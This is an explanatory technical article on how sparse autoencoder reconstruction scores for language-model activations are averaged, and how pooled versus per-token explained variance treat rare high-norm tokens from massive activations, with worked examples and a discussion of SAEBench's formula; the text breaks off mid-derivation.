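# How Reconstruction Scores Are Averaged, and How the Choice Hides Errors on Rare High-Norm Tokens

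## What is being reconstructed, and why do a few tokens have enormous norms?

Mechanistic interpretability studies what a neural network computes by examining its internal states. One of its standard tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that breaks each internal state of a language model, which is a vector, into a short list of components. Researchers judge an SAE in large part by its reconstruction score, which measures how closely those components add up to the original vector. The score averages errors over many thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A few tokens have vectors with norms, or lengths, tens or hundreds of times larger than the rest, so the score depends considerably on how the average is taken.

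### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and, in many models, a special marker at the beginning. An embedding table turns each token into a vector of *d* numbers (768 in GPT-2, 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). The vector then goes through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. For each token, it assigns weights that sum to one to that token and all earlier ones, and brings in information from those positions in proportion to their weights. The feed-forward block works on each position separately.

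Neither block replaces the vector. Each one reads a normalized copy and adds its own output to the original:

h(i+1) = h(i) + F_i( norm( h(i) ) )

Here h(i) is the vector that enters block i, and F_i is what that block computes. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the only channel through which the parts of the model pass information to each other.

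A token's activation is the vector that the residual stream holds for it at one layer. (Some papers use the word for a single coordinate of that vector, which is how the term "massive activation" came about.) The norm of an activation x is its length in the ordinary geometric sense:

‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²)

These activations are what an SAE reconstructs. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use a typical design. The encoder subtracts the average activation and a bias, multiplies the result by a matrix, adds a second bias, sets negative entries to zero and keeps only the 64 largest. For GPT-2 this turns 768 numbers into a code z with 3,072 entries, of which at most 64 differ from zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

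x̂ = μ + b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

where μ is the average activation, b is the bias that the encoder subtracted, and each d_j is a learned direction of length one. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² as small as possible on average over five million activations.

The directions d_j are the SAE's features, and researchers hope that each one stands for something a person can name. For example, one feature might respond to legal boilerplate and another to Python tracebacks (chanind-goodfire, *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire). A sparse code on its own would be easy to produce but of little use. The reconstruction term in the training objective prevents the encoder from producing neat labels that fail to preserve the activation, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains.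 If a reconstruction misses part of an activation, the list of features misses it too, and a researcher who reads only the list cannot tell that anything is missing.

Squared error weights high-norm activations very heavily. Suppose an SAE's reconstruction error on every token is 10% of the activation's norm. The squared error is then 0.01 on a token with norm 1 and 100 on a token with norm 100, so the second token counts as much as 10,000 tokens like the first, both in training and in any score that sums squared errors. This matters because norms of that size do occur.

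### How a massive activation arises

Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, described attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first in the text, that receive a lot of attention although they carry little content. Mingjie Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, described extreme values in a few coordinates of a few tokens, often the same tokens that act as attention sinks. They counted a value as massive if it exceeded 100 and was at least 1,000 times the median in its layer. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, report that these cutoffs do not work for small models, which have the same pattern at lower values.

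*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete account of the mechanism. Its first author, Shangwen Sun, is not the Sun of the 2024 paper. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so all of its attention weight falls on itself, and the attention block reduces to a linear map that is the same for every prompt. That map pushes the token's vector toward a particular trigger direction. The token's meaning hardly matters, since when the team placed every vocabulary item at the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98.4% of the items developed massive activations there, though they rarely did so at later positions. Periods and newlines can develop them at later positions because their embeddings cause early attention heads to put most of the weight on the token itself, which imitates the isolation of the first position.

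An early feed-forward block then amplifies whatever lies along the trigger direction. In Llama 2 7B this happens in the second of 32 layers. For each affected coordinate k, the output of the block is approximately

output_k ≈ λ_k (s · h)²

where h is the normalized input, s is the trigger direction and λ_k is a very large constant stored in the block's weights. Because of the square, a token that lines up well with s gets an enormous output and a token that lines up poorly gets almost none. All the affected coordinates have nearly the same s, so they jump together and keep nearly fixed proportions to one another.

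The spike then persists through the middle layers because each layer only adds to the residual stream, and the values these layers add in those coordinates are two to three orders of magnitude smaller. It lasts until a late block adds a value of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, that block is in the second-to-last layer.

The share of variance along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which activations vary most, shows the same rise, plateau and fall. Massive activations increase this share because they all point in nearly the same direction. Delisle and Tan tracked it through the twelve layers of Pythia-160M, a small open model. PC1 accounts for 5% of the variance at the embedding and 10%, 21%, 59% and 93% after the first four layers. It stays near 90% for several more layers and ends at 6% after the final normalization. In untrained copies of the model, it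 never gets much above 5%.

The last step is normalization, and it is what links the spike to the attention sink. Before each block, Llama-style models rescale the vector with an operation called RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

If a few coordinates supply nearly all of ‖h‖, dividing by ‖h‖ reduces those coordinates to moderate size and shrinks the rest to almost nothing. High-norm tokens with quite different content therefore enter the next block as nearly identical vectors. Sun and colleagues measured cosine similarities close to 1 among them. Attention heads compare each token's query with the keys of other tokens, and a constant normalized vector produces a constant key. Many heads end up with queries that match this key better than any other, so their spare attention goes there by default.

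Because of normalization, the blocks that read an activation are affected by its direction and hardly at all by its length, but a squared-error score is extremely sensitive to length.

### Where the accounts disagree

The 2026 papers agree that the spike begins in an early feed-forward block and that the residual stream carries it onward, but they differ on what triggers it. The formula above assumes that SiLU, the nonlinear function inside the feed-forward block, leaves its input nearly unchanged for spike tokens. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in six models and found it approximately true only in Llama 2 7B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine similarity between SiLU's input and output was 0.23.

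Their alternative is that a single input coordinate acts as a gate. In Llama-3.2-1B it is coordinate 894, which was 8.8 for the first token of a sample sequence while every other coordinate stayed below 2. Massive activations appeared at the output when they fed the block random vectors with the largest value moved into coordinate 894, but not when they moved that value into a different coordinate. This is more direct evidence than an approximation of the weights, because the experiment manipulates the supposed cause. One simplifying assumption fails in most of the six models, but the two accounts are closer than they first appear. A single coordinate is a special case of a direction, and in both accounts the output grows with the square of the input.

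A third team, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, attribute massive activations partly to the normalization step just before the feed-forward block, whose learned scaling factors enlarge the relevant coordinates. Without that step, the massive activation in Qwen3-4B shrank but remained. Without the feed-forward block, a spike still formed in the middle layers and then faded. Part of the difference from Sun and colleagues' account is only in where the scaling factors are counted, since Sun and colleagues fold them into the weights that follow. The claim that a single layer produces the massive activation is harder to generalize. Shi and colleagues found such a layer in ten models, somewhere between layer 2 and layer 7, but none was a Pythia model, and the PC1 figures for Pythia-160M look more like a gradual rise over several layers.

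Researchers disagree more substantively about whether massive activations cause attention sinks. Shi and colleagues treat sinks as a downstream result of massive activations, and an experiment by Mao and colleagues gives this some support. When they overwrote the first token's gating coordinate with a strongly negative value, the massive activations disappeared and the token's average share of attention fell from 0.89 to about 0.46. But when Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with altered designs, sinks persisted even as the largest activations shrank. An extra normalization at the output of each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but a standard measure of how common sinks are fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. Replacing normalization with a bounded function applied to each coordinate separately cut the largest activation to 153, and the sink measure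 rose to 61.0%.

These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of models. In a standard trained model, the sink depends partly on the spike, though nearly half of the attention stayed on the first token after the spike was removed. A model trained under a different design forms sinks by other means. The large norms are therefore largely a by-product of how most current models normalize their inputs, but deleting them from a model that has them can still harm it.

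Their exact size also depends heavily on how the model is trained. McClendon and colleagues continued training a small model from near the peak of its activation scale. The typical size of activations declined with weight decay, a routine setting that steadily shrinks a model's weights, and kept rising without it. The result was similar in the 7-billion-parameter runs, where the largest activation passed 12,000 with weight decay switched off and the model predicted text slightly worse. The affected coordinates have no special meaning either. They are fixed within a trained model, but three training runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds had none of their top three coordinates in common. A norm ratio is therefore not a measure of how much a token matters.

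### Which tokens, and how large

*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that massive activations occur mostly on initial tokens and on tokens with little meaning of their own, such as punctuation marks. How far they extend beyond the first position depends on the model. Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share of the variance with and without the first position. If only the first token has massive activations, PC1 should no longer dominate when that token is left out.

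| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | PC1 share, first position left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2, and in Llama as people normally run it, the problem is confined to the first position. In Pythia and Qwen, it also occurs at later positions, so dropping the first token from an evaluation fixes very little. Surprisingly, tokens at later positions in Llama develop the same pattern when the tokenizer does not add its usual start marker (third row), so even for one model the answer depends on how the input is prepared. In Gemma-2-2B, the special tokens are responsible. PC1's share drops from 77% to 15% when they are left out, and it is only 9% if the tokenizer never adds the start marker.

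The clearest figures for these norms come from a post by chanind-goodfire, which tests how SAEs trained at low numerical precision handle large inputs. Over samples of two million tokens, activations at the start of a sequence had 54.84 times the norm of ordinary tokens in Qwen2.5-3B, and 13.72 times in Gemma-2-2b. (An appendix to the post gives a slightly lower maximum, 51.6.) A squared-error score depends on the squares of these ratios, about 3,007 and 188, so the fourfold difference between the models becomes sixteenfold. In a sequence of 1,024 tokens with one such token at the start and the rest at the ordinary norm, the first token would hold about 75% of the total squared norm in the Qwen model and 16% in the Gemma model.

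Other kinds of network vary even more. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a measure of outlier severity before and after rescaling every token to the same length. A large change indicates very unequal norms. The median change was a factor of 5.3 in the vision model DINOv3-7B, 2.5 in GPT-2 and 1.1 in the protein model ESM3, whose tokens already have similar norms.

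### Heavy tail or two groups

People often call such norms heavy-tailed. In probability theory, a distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. When people apply the term to activations, they usually mean more loosely that a small share of tokens supplies a large share of the total, and that the mean is far above the median. Two quite different distribution shapes fit this looser meaning.

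One shape is a smooth tail, with some tokens at 5 times the median norm, fewer at 10 times, fewer still at 20, and no natural cutoff. If the share of tokens above t falls as 1/t², raising the cutoff from 5 to 20 times the median leaves one sixteenth as many tokens above it. The other shape is two separate groups, ordinary tokens and high-norm tokens, with almost nothing in between. Any cutoff in the gap then selects the same tokens. This second shape need not be heavy-tailed, because the norms in the upper group can have a maximum.

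Delisle and Tan effectively tested this while studying Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Qwen models whose makers had removed extreme activations from the training data without stating the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm, and each removed about 0.8% of the activations at the early and middle layers they tested. This is strong evidence that the norms fall into two groups, at least in these models and layers. The fraction removed is also close to 1 in 128, which would fit roughly one high-norm token per context, since their contexts were 128 tokens long.

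Summary statistics alone can mislead about how many tokens have enormous norms. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the norms of 20,480 tokens in small experimental models that run the same layers repeatedly. Under one training method the norms were large but nearly uniform, with a mean of 5,644 and a median of 5,493. Under another the median was 2,986 and the mean 63,347, which the paper describes as a heavy tail with 1% of tokens reaching extreme values. But far more than 1% must lie well above the median, because the largest norm in that model was 375,295, so 1% of tokens could add at most about 3,750 to the mean. The 99th percentile, 342,685, is within a tenth of the maximum, which looks more like a second group of tokens with a ceiling on their norms than a tail that thins out gradually.

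Within the sink token of Pythia-410m, the gap between the largest coordinates and the rest grew during training. McClendon and colleagues ranked the token's coordinates by size and looked for the largest jump between neighbors in the ranking. Early in training there was hardly any jump, but by the end the leading coordinates were about 17 times as large as the next. This measurement doesn't show whether high-norm tokens separate from other tokens on a similar schedule.

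The distinction matters when scoring an SAE. If the tokens form two groups with a gap between their norms, any cutoff in the gap gives the same split, so a researcher can report the error on each side without having to defend the choice. If the norms form a smooth tail, the reported errors depend on where the researcher puts the cutoff.

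## How are the errors on thousands of tokens turned into one score?

A reconstruction score starts from two numbers for each token. Let x_t be the activation of token t, x̂_t the SAE's reconstruction of it, and μ the average activation over all N tokens in the evaluation. The two numbers are the squared error and the squared distance from the mean:

E_t = ‖x_t − x̂_t‖²

D_t = ‖x_t − μ‖²

D_t is the baseline because it is the squared error from predicting μ for every token. The per-token error ratio is r_t = E_t / D_t. A ratio of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and a ratio of 1 means the SAE did no better than μ. The ratio has no upper limit because a reconstruction can be further from the activation than μ is.

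The scores differ in whether they add up before dividing or divide before averaging:

pooled error ratio = (E_1 + … + E_N) / (D_1 + … + D_N)

mean per-token error ratio = (r_1 + … + r_N) / N

Explained variance is one minus either of these. Some papers report the ratio itself and call it the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Researchers use both names for both formulas, but the names are literally correct only for the pooled one, because the sum of the D_t divided by N is the variance of the activations. An average of ratios is not a fraction of any variance.

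### Two averages of the same ratios

Because E_t = D_t × r_t, the pooled error ratio is also an average of the per-token ratios, but a weighted one:

pooled error ratio = w_1 r_1 + … + w_N r_N, where w_t = D_t / (D_1 + … + D_N)

Each token's weight is its share of the total squared distance from the mean. In the mean per-token error ratio, every token has the weight 1/N instead. The two scores agree when all tokens have the same ratio, and otherwise the gap depends on whether the ratios tend to rise or fall with distance from the mean. (The same algebra works for directions in place of tokens, and Delisle and Tan use it to separate PC1 from everything else.)

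Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 tokens. For 999 of them the squared distance from the mean is 1, and for one high-norm token it is 10,000, so its distance from the mean is 100 times that of the others. The total is 10,999. The high-norm token therefore has a weight of 0.909 in the pooled score, and the other 999 share the remaining 0.091. That is more lopsided than the Qwen2.5-3B sequence described earlier, where the first token held about 75% of the squared norm, but not wildly so. Now consider three SAEs:

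| Case | Ratio on ordinary tokens | Ratio on the high-norm token | Pooled error ratio | Mean per-token error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.200 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.927 | 0.201 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.055 | 0.599 |

The SAE in case C misses 60% of the squared distance on 999 out of 1,000 tokens, yet a researcher using the pooled score can accurately report that it explains 94.5% of the variance. The pooled score for A is 98.2%, so both SAEs look good and A looks only slightly better, even though C's squared error on ordinary tokens is three times A's.

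The mean per-token error ratio measures error on ordinary tokens fairly well in all three cases, but the high-norm token barely affects it. Between cases A and B, the reconstruction of that token goes from perfect to worthless, and the mean ratio changes by only 0.001. The pooled score rises from 0.018 to 0.927. But anyone who saw only the 0.927 would probably conclude that the SAE in case B had learned nothing, even though it reconstructs the other 999 tokens exactly as well as the SAE in case A.

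### Ratios above 1 and tokens near the mean

A failure on a rare high-norm token can noticeably raise the per-token mean, but only if the failure is extreme. If a share p of the tokens have high norms, and the SAE does no worse on them than μ would, their errors can raise the score by at most p, which is 0.001 here. A ratio far above 1 can raise it much more. In case A, a ratio of 300 on the high-norm token raises the score from 0.200 to 0.500, but the error vector would have to be about 17 times as long as the token's distance from the mean, which is already large.

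Large ratios arise much more easily on ordinary tokens. Suppose the SAE in case A mistakes one ordinary token for a high-norm token and adds a spike. The squared error on that token is then about 10,000, and since its squared distance is 1, its error ratio is also about 10,000. The mean per-token error ratio jumps to 10.2, an "explained variance" of minus 9.2, whereas it hardly changes when the SAE misses a spike. The pooled error ratio becomes 0.927, exactly as in case B, where the SAE missed a real spike, so the pooled score can't be used to distinguish the two errors.

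The same sensitivity makes the per-token mean unstable for tokens close to the mean activation. If one ordinary token in case A had a squared distance of 0.001 from the mean instead of 1, and the SAE's squared error on it stayed at 0.2, its ratio would be 200. That single token would double the score from 0.200 to 0.400, though the reconstruction would be no worse. The pooled score would stay at 0.018. An activation with hundreds of coordinates is unlikely to be close to the mean in all of them at once, so such tokens may be rare in practice, but a few could distort the average.

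### Averaging over dimensions or batches

A third kind of score computes a pooled ratio separately for each of the d coordinates and then averages the d results:

R_j = Σ_t (x_tj − x̂_tj)² / Σ_t (x_tj − μ_j)²

per-dimension score = (R_1 + … + R_d) / d

Massive activations sit in a few coordinates, so they dominate only a few of the R_j. They therefore have little influence on the score, and failing to reconstruct them barely changes it. Unlike the pooled and per-token scores, this one depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the space changes no lengths, so every E_t and D_t stays the same. But if a rotation spread the spike evenly over all the coordinates, the spike would dominate every R_j, and the average would match the pooled value.

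Another variant computes the ratio within one batch of tokens at a time. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes each variance over the tokens of an evaluation batch. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) does much the same for CLIP, a model that links images with text, and measures distances from the batch's own mean. An evaluation with several batches also needs a way to combine their ratios, and a plain average lies between the two main scores. This average equals the pooled score when there is only one batch, and it approaches the per-token mean as the batches shrink toward one token each, provided distances are still measured from the overall mean.

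The table applies these variants to the three cases. The batch calculation splits the 1,000 tokens into ten groups of 100 and keeps the overall mean. The dimension calculation assumes 100 coordinates, with the spike in one and the ordinary variance spread evenly over all of them.

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over ten batches | 0.180 | 0.279 | 0.541 |
| Average over 100 dimensions | 0.198 | 0.208 | 0.594 |

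For the SAE in case A, the batch average is ten times the pooled score, even though both are computed from the same tokens and reconstructions. Nine of the ten batches contain no high-norm token, so high-norm tokens don't affect their ratios. This wouldn't happen in many language-model evaluations. If every context has one high-norm token and every batch has dozens of contexts, the batches have similar ratios and their average is close to the pooled score. Batch size matters when high-norm tokens are so rare that many batches have none.

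Using each batch's own mean also distorts the score. In a batch of 100, a token 100 units away pulls the mean by about one unit. This roughly doubles the other 99 tokens' squared distances from the mean and so roughly halves their ratios, even though the reconstructions haven't changed.

### With or without the mean

Some scores leave out μ and divide by squared norms. The total squared norm splits into two parts:

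Σ ‖x_t‖² = Σ ‖x_t − μ‖² + N ‖μ‖²

The denominator therefore grows by N‖μ‖², which shrinks the error ratio. If the mean accounts for a share m of the total squared norm, the uncentered pooled ratio is (1 − m) times the usual one. An SAE that outputs μ for every token explains none of the variance by the usual formula but recovers a share m of the squared norm.

*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) uses this uncentered version. It keeps the customary name, explained variance, but notes that the quantity is the fraction of the squared norm that the reconstruction recovers. The paper sums over 300 text samples from each of two corpora and excludes the tokens, fewer than one in a thousand, that would otherwise dominate the sum. In layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, these tokens account for essentially all of the reconstruction error. The SAE may still reconstruct them well relative to their norm. In the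 1,000-token example, a ratio of 0.02 on the high-norm token gives a squared error of 200, equal to the total from the other 999 tokens in case A.

Other papers subtract a mean from the errors as well. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) computes explained variance as

1 − Σ_i Var(x_i − x̂_i) / Σ_i Var(x_i)

where i runs over the coordinates and each variance is over all scored tokens. Since the sums come before the division, this is a pooled score. But the variance of the errors does not include their average, so an SAE whose reconstructions were all off by the same vector would pay no penalty for it. If that constant offset had a squared length of 0.5 in the example, and had nothing to do with the other errors, it would raise the mean per-token error ratio in case A from 0.2 to about 0.7 and the pooled ratio from 0.018 to 0.064. It would not change the *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*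 score at all. A well-trained SAE should have little constant offset on text like its training data, because its bias can absorb it, so this is mainly a concern when the evaluation text is different.

*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) writes its main metric as Var(x − x̂) / Var(x). This common notation doesn't specify how to reduce the variance of a vector to a single number, and the pooled and per-dimension scores differ in how they do this.

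### Scores that ignore length

A researcher can also remove the differences in norm before scoring. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, rescale every token's activation to length one before they train and evaluate SAEs on Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B. They do it to keep the scale consistent across models, but it also changes what an explained-variance score measures. Write u_t for the rescaled activation, û_t for its reconstruction and ū for the average of the u_t. Since every u_t has length one, the squared distances from ū add up to N(1 − ‖ū‖²), and the pooled error ratio becomes

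(average of ‖u_t − û_t‖²) / (1 − ‖ū‖²)

The denominator is the same for every token, so this pooled score is a plain average over tokens times a constant. It counts every token equally, as the per-token mean does, but a token close to the mean can't inflate it. It shares the per-token mean's weakness, because one high-norm token in 1,000 gets only a thousandth of the weight, even if its reconstruction fails completely. The SAE also never has to reproduce the original norm, so a researcher has to get that norm from somewhere else to put a reconstruction back into the model.

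Rescaling each token separately is different from multiplying all activations by one constant. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, uses a single constant during training to bring the average squared norm to one. This multiplies every E_t and D_t by the same factor, which cancels in any ratio, and high-norm tokens stay just as large relative to the others.

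Mean cosine similarity is the average over tokens of the cosine between each activation and its reconstruction. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. It ignores length, so a reconstruction with the right direction and half the right length still scores 1. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* reports mean cosine similarity alongside explained variance.

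Cosines also tend to look better than the corresponding error ratios. For a given cosine c, the smallest possible squared error, as a share of the squared norm, is 1 − c², so a cosine of 0.9 means an error of at least 19%. If the mean activation in the example is zero and each reconstruction has the best length for its direction, the mean cosine similarity is 0.895 in case A, 0.894 in case B (counting the lost high-norm token as 0) and 0.633 in case C. If the mean is not zero, the cosines can be high just because all the activations share a large common component, and any reconstruction that includes it points in roughly the right direction.

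An online guide to SAEBench by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) lists cosine similarity alongside squared error, explained variance and the L2 ratio, which compares the lengths of reconstructions and originals. Shrinking a reconstruction changes the L2 ratio but not the cosine similarity. Neither metric weights tokens by distance from the mean, so if each is a plain average over tokens, a failure on a rare high-norm token barely changes either score.

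### A comparison that went wrong

In 2025 Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, posted a small experiment on LessWrong. SAEs explain most of the variance in a model's activations, and he had at first taken this as fairly solid evidence that activations are sums of a few features. He tested this with K-means clustering, a much cruder method that sorts activations into a fixed number of groups and replaces each activation with its group's average. This is roughly equivalent to an SAE with one active feature per token. If clustering explained as much variance as a real SAE, a high score would be weak evidence that activations are sums of features.

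He ran it on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, with 4,096 and 16,384 clusters to match the dictionary sizes of the SAEs. The SAE scores came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAEBench results. Clustering explained up to 90% of the variance, and only SAEs with more than 100 active features matched it, which looked bad for SAEs.

Josh Engels and SAEBench co-lead author Adam Karvonen pointed out mistakes in Heimersheim's comparison. He had forgotten to subtract the mean in his own calculation. More importantly, he had computed a pooled score for the clusters, while the SAE scores from Neuronpedia were averages of per-token ratios. When he recomputed every score with the pooled formula and subtracted the mean, clustering explained 72% to 87% of the variance, about the same as the plainest SAEs and less than the better ones, which often passed 90%. He concluded that the result was not evidence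 for or against SAEs.

Heimersheim described the missing mean as a minor error, and it was the smaller of the two, but it was not negligible. His logs have explained variance for the same clusterings with and without the mean subtracted:

| Layer and clusters | Mean not subtracted | Mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, 4,096 | 0.889 | 0.857 |
| Layer 3, 16,384 | 0.902 | 0.874 |
| Layer 4, 4,096 | 0.804 | 0.720 |
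| Layer 4, 16,384 | 0.826 | 0.751 |

By the formula for uncentered scores, these pairs imply that the mean activation accounts for about 22% of the total squared norm in layer 3 and 30% in layer 4, regardless of the number of clusters. In layer 4, this is enough to raise a score by eight percentage points.

The larger error had made the SAEs look worse than they were. This would be expected if the SAEs rebuilt tokens far from the mean relatively well, as in cases A and C, where the mean per-token error ratio is about eleven times the pooled ratio.

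### A definition or a bug?

SAEBench and SAELens, a software library for training and evaluating SAEs, divided a numerator by a denominator to get a ratio for each token, then took the mean of the ratios. One reader of the code thought that it already summed the numerator and the denominator before dividing. Heimersheim replied that those sums ran over the coordinates of each vector, not over the tokens.

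Another commenter thought this was very likely a bug and not a deliberate definition, since the result is not a fraction of the variance and the denominators can come close to zero. Heimersheim also preferred the pooled formula, which matches the standard statistical definition. He and Lucius Bushnaq couldn't think of a natural quantity that the averaged version corresponds to. But he had the impression that people regarded the two as alternative definitions, and he contacted the SAEBench developers about changing the code or offering both.

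The objection is right that a score called explained variance should be a share of the variance. Using the name for anything else can cause confusion, as it did for Heimersheim. But the averaged ratio is still meaningful, because it is the expected error ratio of a token picked at random, which is close to what a researcher wants to know before reading an SAE's features on arbitrary text. The pooled ratio instead measures how much of the total squared distance the SAE has missed, regardless of which tokens that distance comes from.

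For the SAEs that Heimersheim plotted, the two scores were roughly proportional, with a different constant in each layer. He inferred that either score could be used to compare SAEs, as long as the same one was used throughout and the SAEs did not do systematically better or worse on tokens closer to the mean. When the second condition holds, he argued, the denominators only add noise and change the overall scale.

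That condition has two possible readings. If the error ratio r_t is unrelated to the distance D_t, the two scores are approximately equal, which is more than proportional. If it is the squared error E_t that is unrelated to D_t, then

mean per-token ratio / pooled ratio ≈ (average of D_t) × (average of 1/D_t)

The right-hand side depends only on the activations, so it would be the same for every SAE in a layer and different in another layer, which is what he saw. The condition is stricter than necessary, because the scores stay proportional whenever all the SAEs spread their errors over the tokens in the same pattern, even if that pattern strongly favors some tokens.

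In the 1,000-token example, the mean per-token ratio is 11.0 times the pooled ratio in case A and 10.8 times in case C. Plotting the two ratios against each other for SAEs like these would give a nearly straight line, even though the pooled scores don't show how well the SAEs reconstruct ordinary tokens. In case B the factor is 0.22, so that SAE would fall far off the line. Heimersheim's SAEs all came from one suite for one small model, so their similar error patterns aren't surprising. His finding is good evidence that the choice of average rarely changes a ranking within such a suite, but much weaker evidence for comparisons between SAEs that treat high-norm tokens differently, for example when one team removed extreme activations from its training data and another did not.

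### What the standard tools report now

Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* calls SAEBench the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs, so SAEBench's formula for explained variance affects many published comparisons. The documentation doesn't make clear which formula it uses today. The 2025 SAEBench paper discusses reconstruction mainly in terms of squared error and the effect on the model's predictions, and its appendix on the core metrics lists several more measures but not explained variance. The online guide describes explained variance as how much of the variability in the data the model captures, which fits both the pooled and the averaged formula.

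The software also changes. The README for version 0.6.0 of the package, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, gives no formula for explained variance. According to the README, the repository will keep changing as libraries such as SAELens are updated, and a separate branch with fixed versions of everything is available for reproducing the paper's results. Heimersheim's reading of the code is therefore a good guide to scores from early 2025, but it doesn't establish what SAEBench or SAELens computes in later versions.

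*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes SAEBench's explained variance as using a variance "computed over the token dimension". This most naturally means a ratio of variances across tokens, which would be a pooled score rather than the average that Heimersheim found. Either the code had changed by then, or the paper describes what the metric's name implies rather than what the code computes.

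The score also depends on which tokens are included. Before computing it, SAEBench excludes the special tokens that mark the beginning, end and padding of a text, because some SAEs were not trained on them. This removes much of the problem from the score in a model like Gemma-2-2B, where special tokens cause most of PC1's dominance. It removes much less in Pythia and Qwen, where ordinary positions also have massive activations.

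A researcher can find out which formula a particular version uses by scoring 1,000 vectors and reconstructions built like case A. A pooled scorer returns an explained variance of about 0.98, and a scorer that averages per-token ratios returns 0.80.

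## What does the statistics of ratio estimators say about the gap?

Survey statisticians were choosing between the same two formulas long before anyone scored an SAE. Shalabh, in *Ratio and Product Methods of Estimation*, uses the example of orchard plots, recording the fruit each plot produces and its area. A statistician can divide total fruit by total area, or calculate the fruit per unit area for each plot and average the results. If E_t replaces fruit and D_t replaces area, the first method gives the pooled error ratio and the second gives the mean per-token error ratio.

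Survey statisticians call both formulas biased, for different reasons. The average of ratios estimates a different quantity from the pooled ratio, and more data doesn't change that. The ratio of averages estimates the pooled ratio, with a bias that normally shrinks as the sample grows.

### A difference of target

Write P for the pooled error ratio over a large body of text, M for the mean per-token error ratio, and m_D for the mean of the squared distances D_t. The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means:

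Cov(r, D) = mean(r_t D_t) − M × m_D

Since r_t D_t is just E_t, the first term is the mean squared error, which equals P × m_D. Dividing by m_D gives

P − M = Cov(r, D) / m_D

*Unbiased Ratio-Type Estimators* (Worthley, 1967) credits this identity to a 1954 note by H. O. Hartley and A. Ross. The identity is exact and holds whatever the distributions of the two quantities.

In case A of the 1,000-token example, the SAE has a ratio of 0.2 on the 999 ordinary tokens and 0 on the high-norm token. M and the mean of the E_t are both 0.1998, and m_D is 10.999. The covariance is 0.1998 − 0.1998 × 10.999 = −1.998, and dividing it by 10.999 gives −0.182, which matches the difference between the two scores, 0.018 − 0.200. The gap is negative because the SAE's ratio is lower on the token that is far from the mean. In case B, where the SAE fails on that token, the gap is +0.727.

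A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, so the same identity can take another form:

P − M = (correlation of r and D) × (standard deviation of r) × CV(D)

CV(D) is the coefficient of variation of the squared distances, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. It is about 28.7 in the example. The per-token ratios in case A have a standard deviation of only 0.0063, but multiplying that by 28.7 gives a gap of 0.18.

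The identity does not depend on the number of tokens. If a researcher evaluates the SAE in case A on a billion tokens with the same mix, the gap is still −0.182. The gap disappears only if the ratio is uncorrelated with squared distance.

Statistics favors one formula over the other in one situation, when the expected ratio is the same at every distance, so that P and M are equal and both formulas estimate the same number. If the variance of E_t around its expected value grows in proportion to D_t, the pooled ratio is the most precise linear unbiased estimate, a result that both Worthley and Shalabh give. If that variance grows with the square of D_t, which means that the per-token ratios are equally noisy at all distances, the same least-squares argument favors the plain average of ratios. But this comparison concerns only precision, so it doesn't help a researcher choose a formula when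 P and M differ, which is when the choice matters.

### The bias of a finite sample

Now suppose that a researcher draws n tokens independently from the large body of text and computes the pooled ratio p = Ē / D̄, where Ē and D̄ are the sample means of E_t and D_t. On average, p isn't exactly P, because D̄ is in the denominator and varies from sample to sample. To see the size of the error, write D̄ = m_D (1 + δ), where δ is the relative error in D̄. Then

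p − P = (Ē − P D̄) / D̄ ≈ (Ē − P D̄)(1 − δ) / m_D

The quantity Ē − P D̄ averages to zero over samples, so only its product with δ contributes to the bias:

bias of p ≈ [P × Var(D) − Cov(E, D)] / (n × m_D²)

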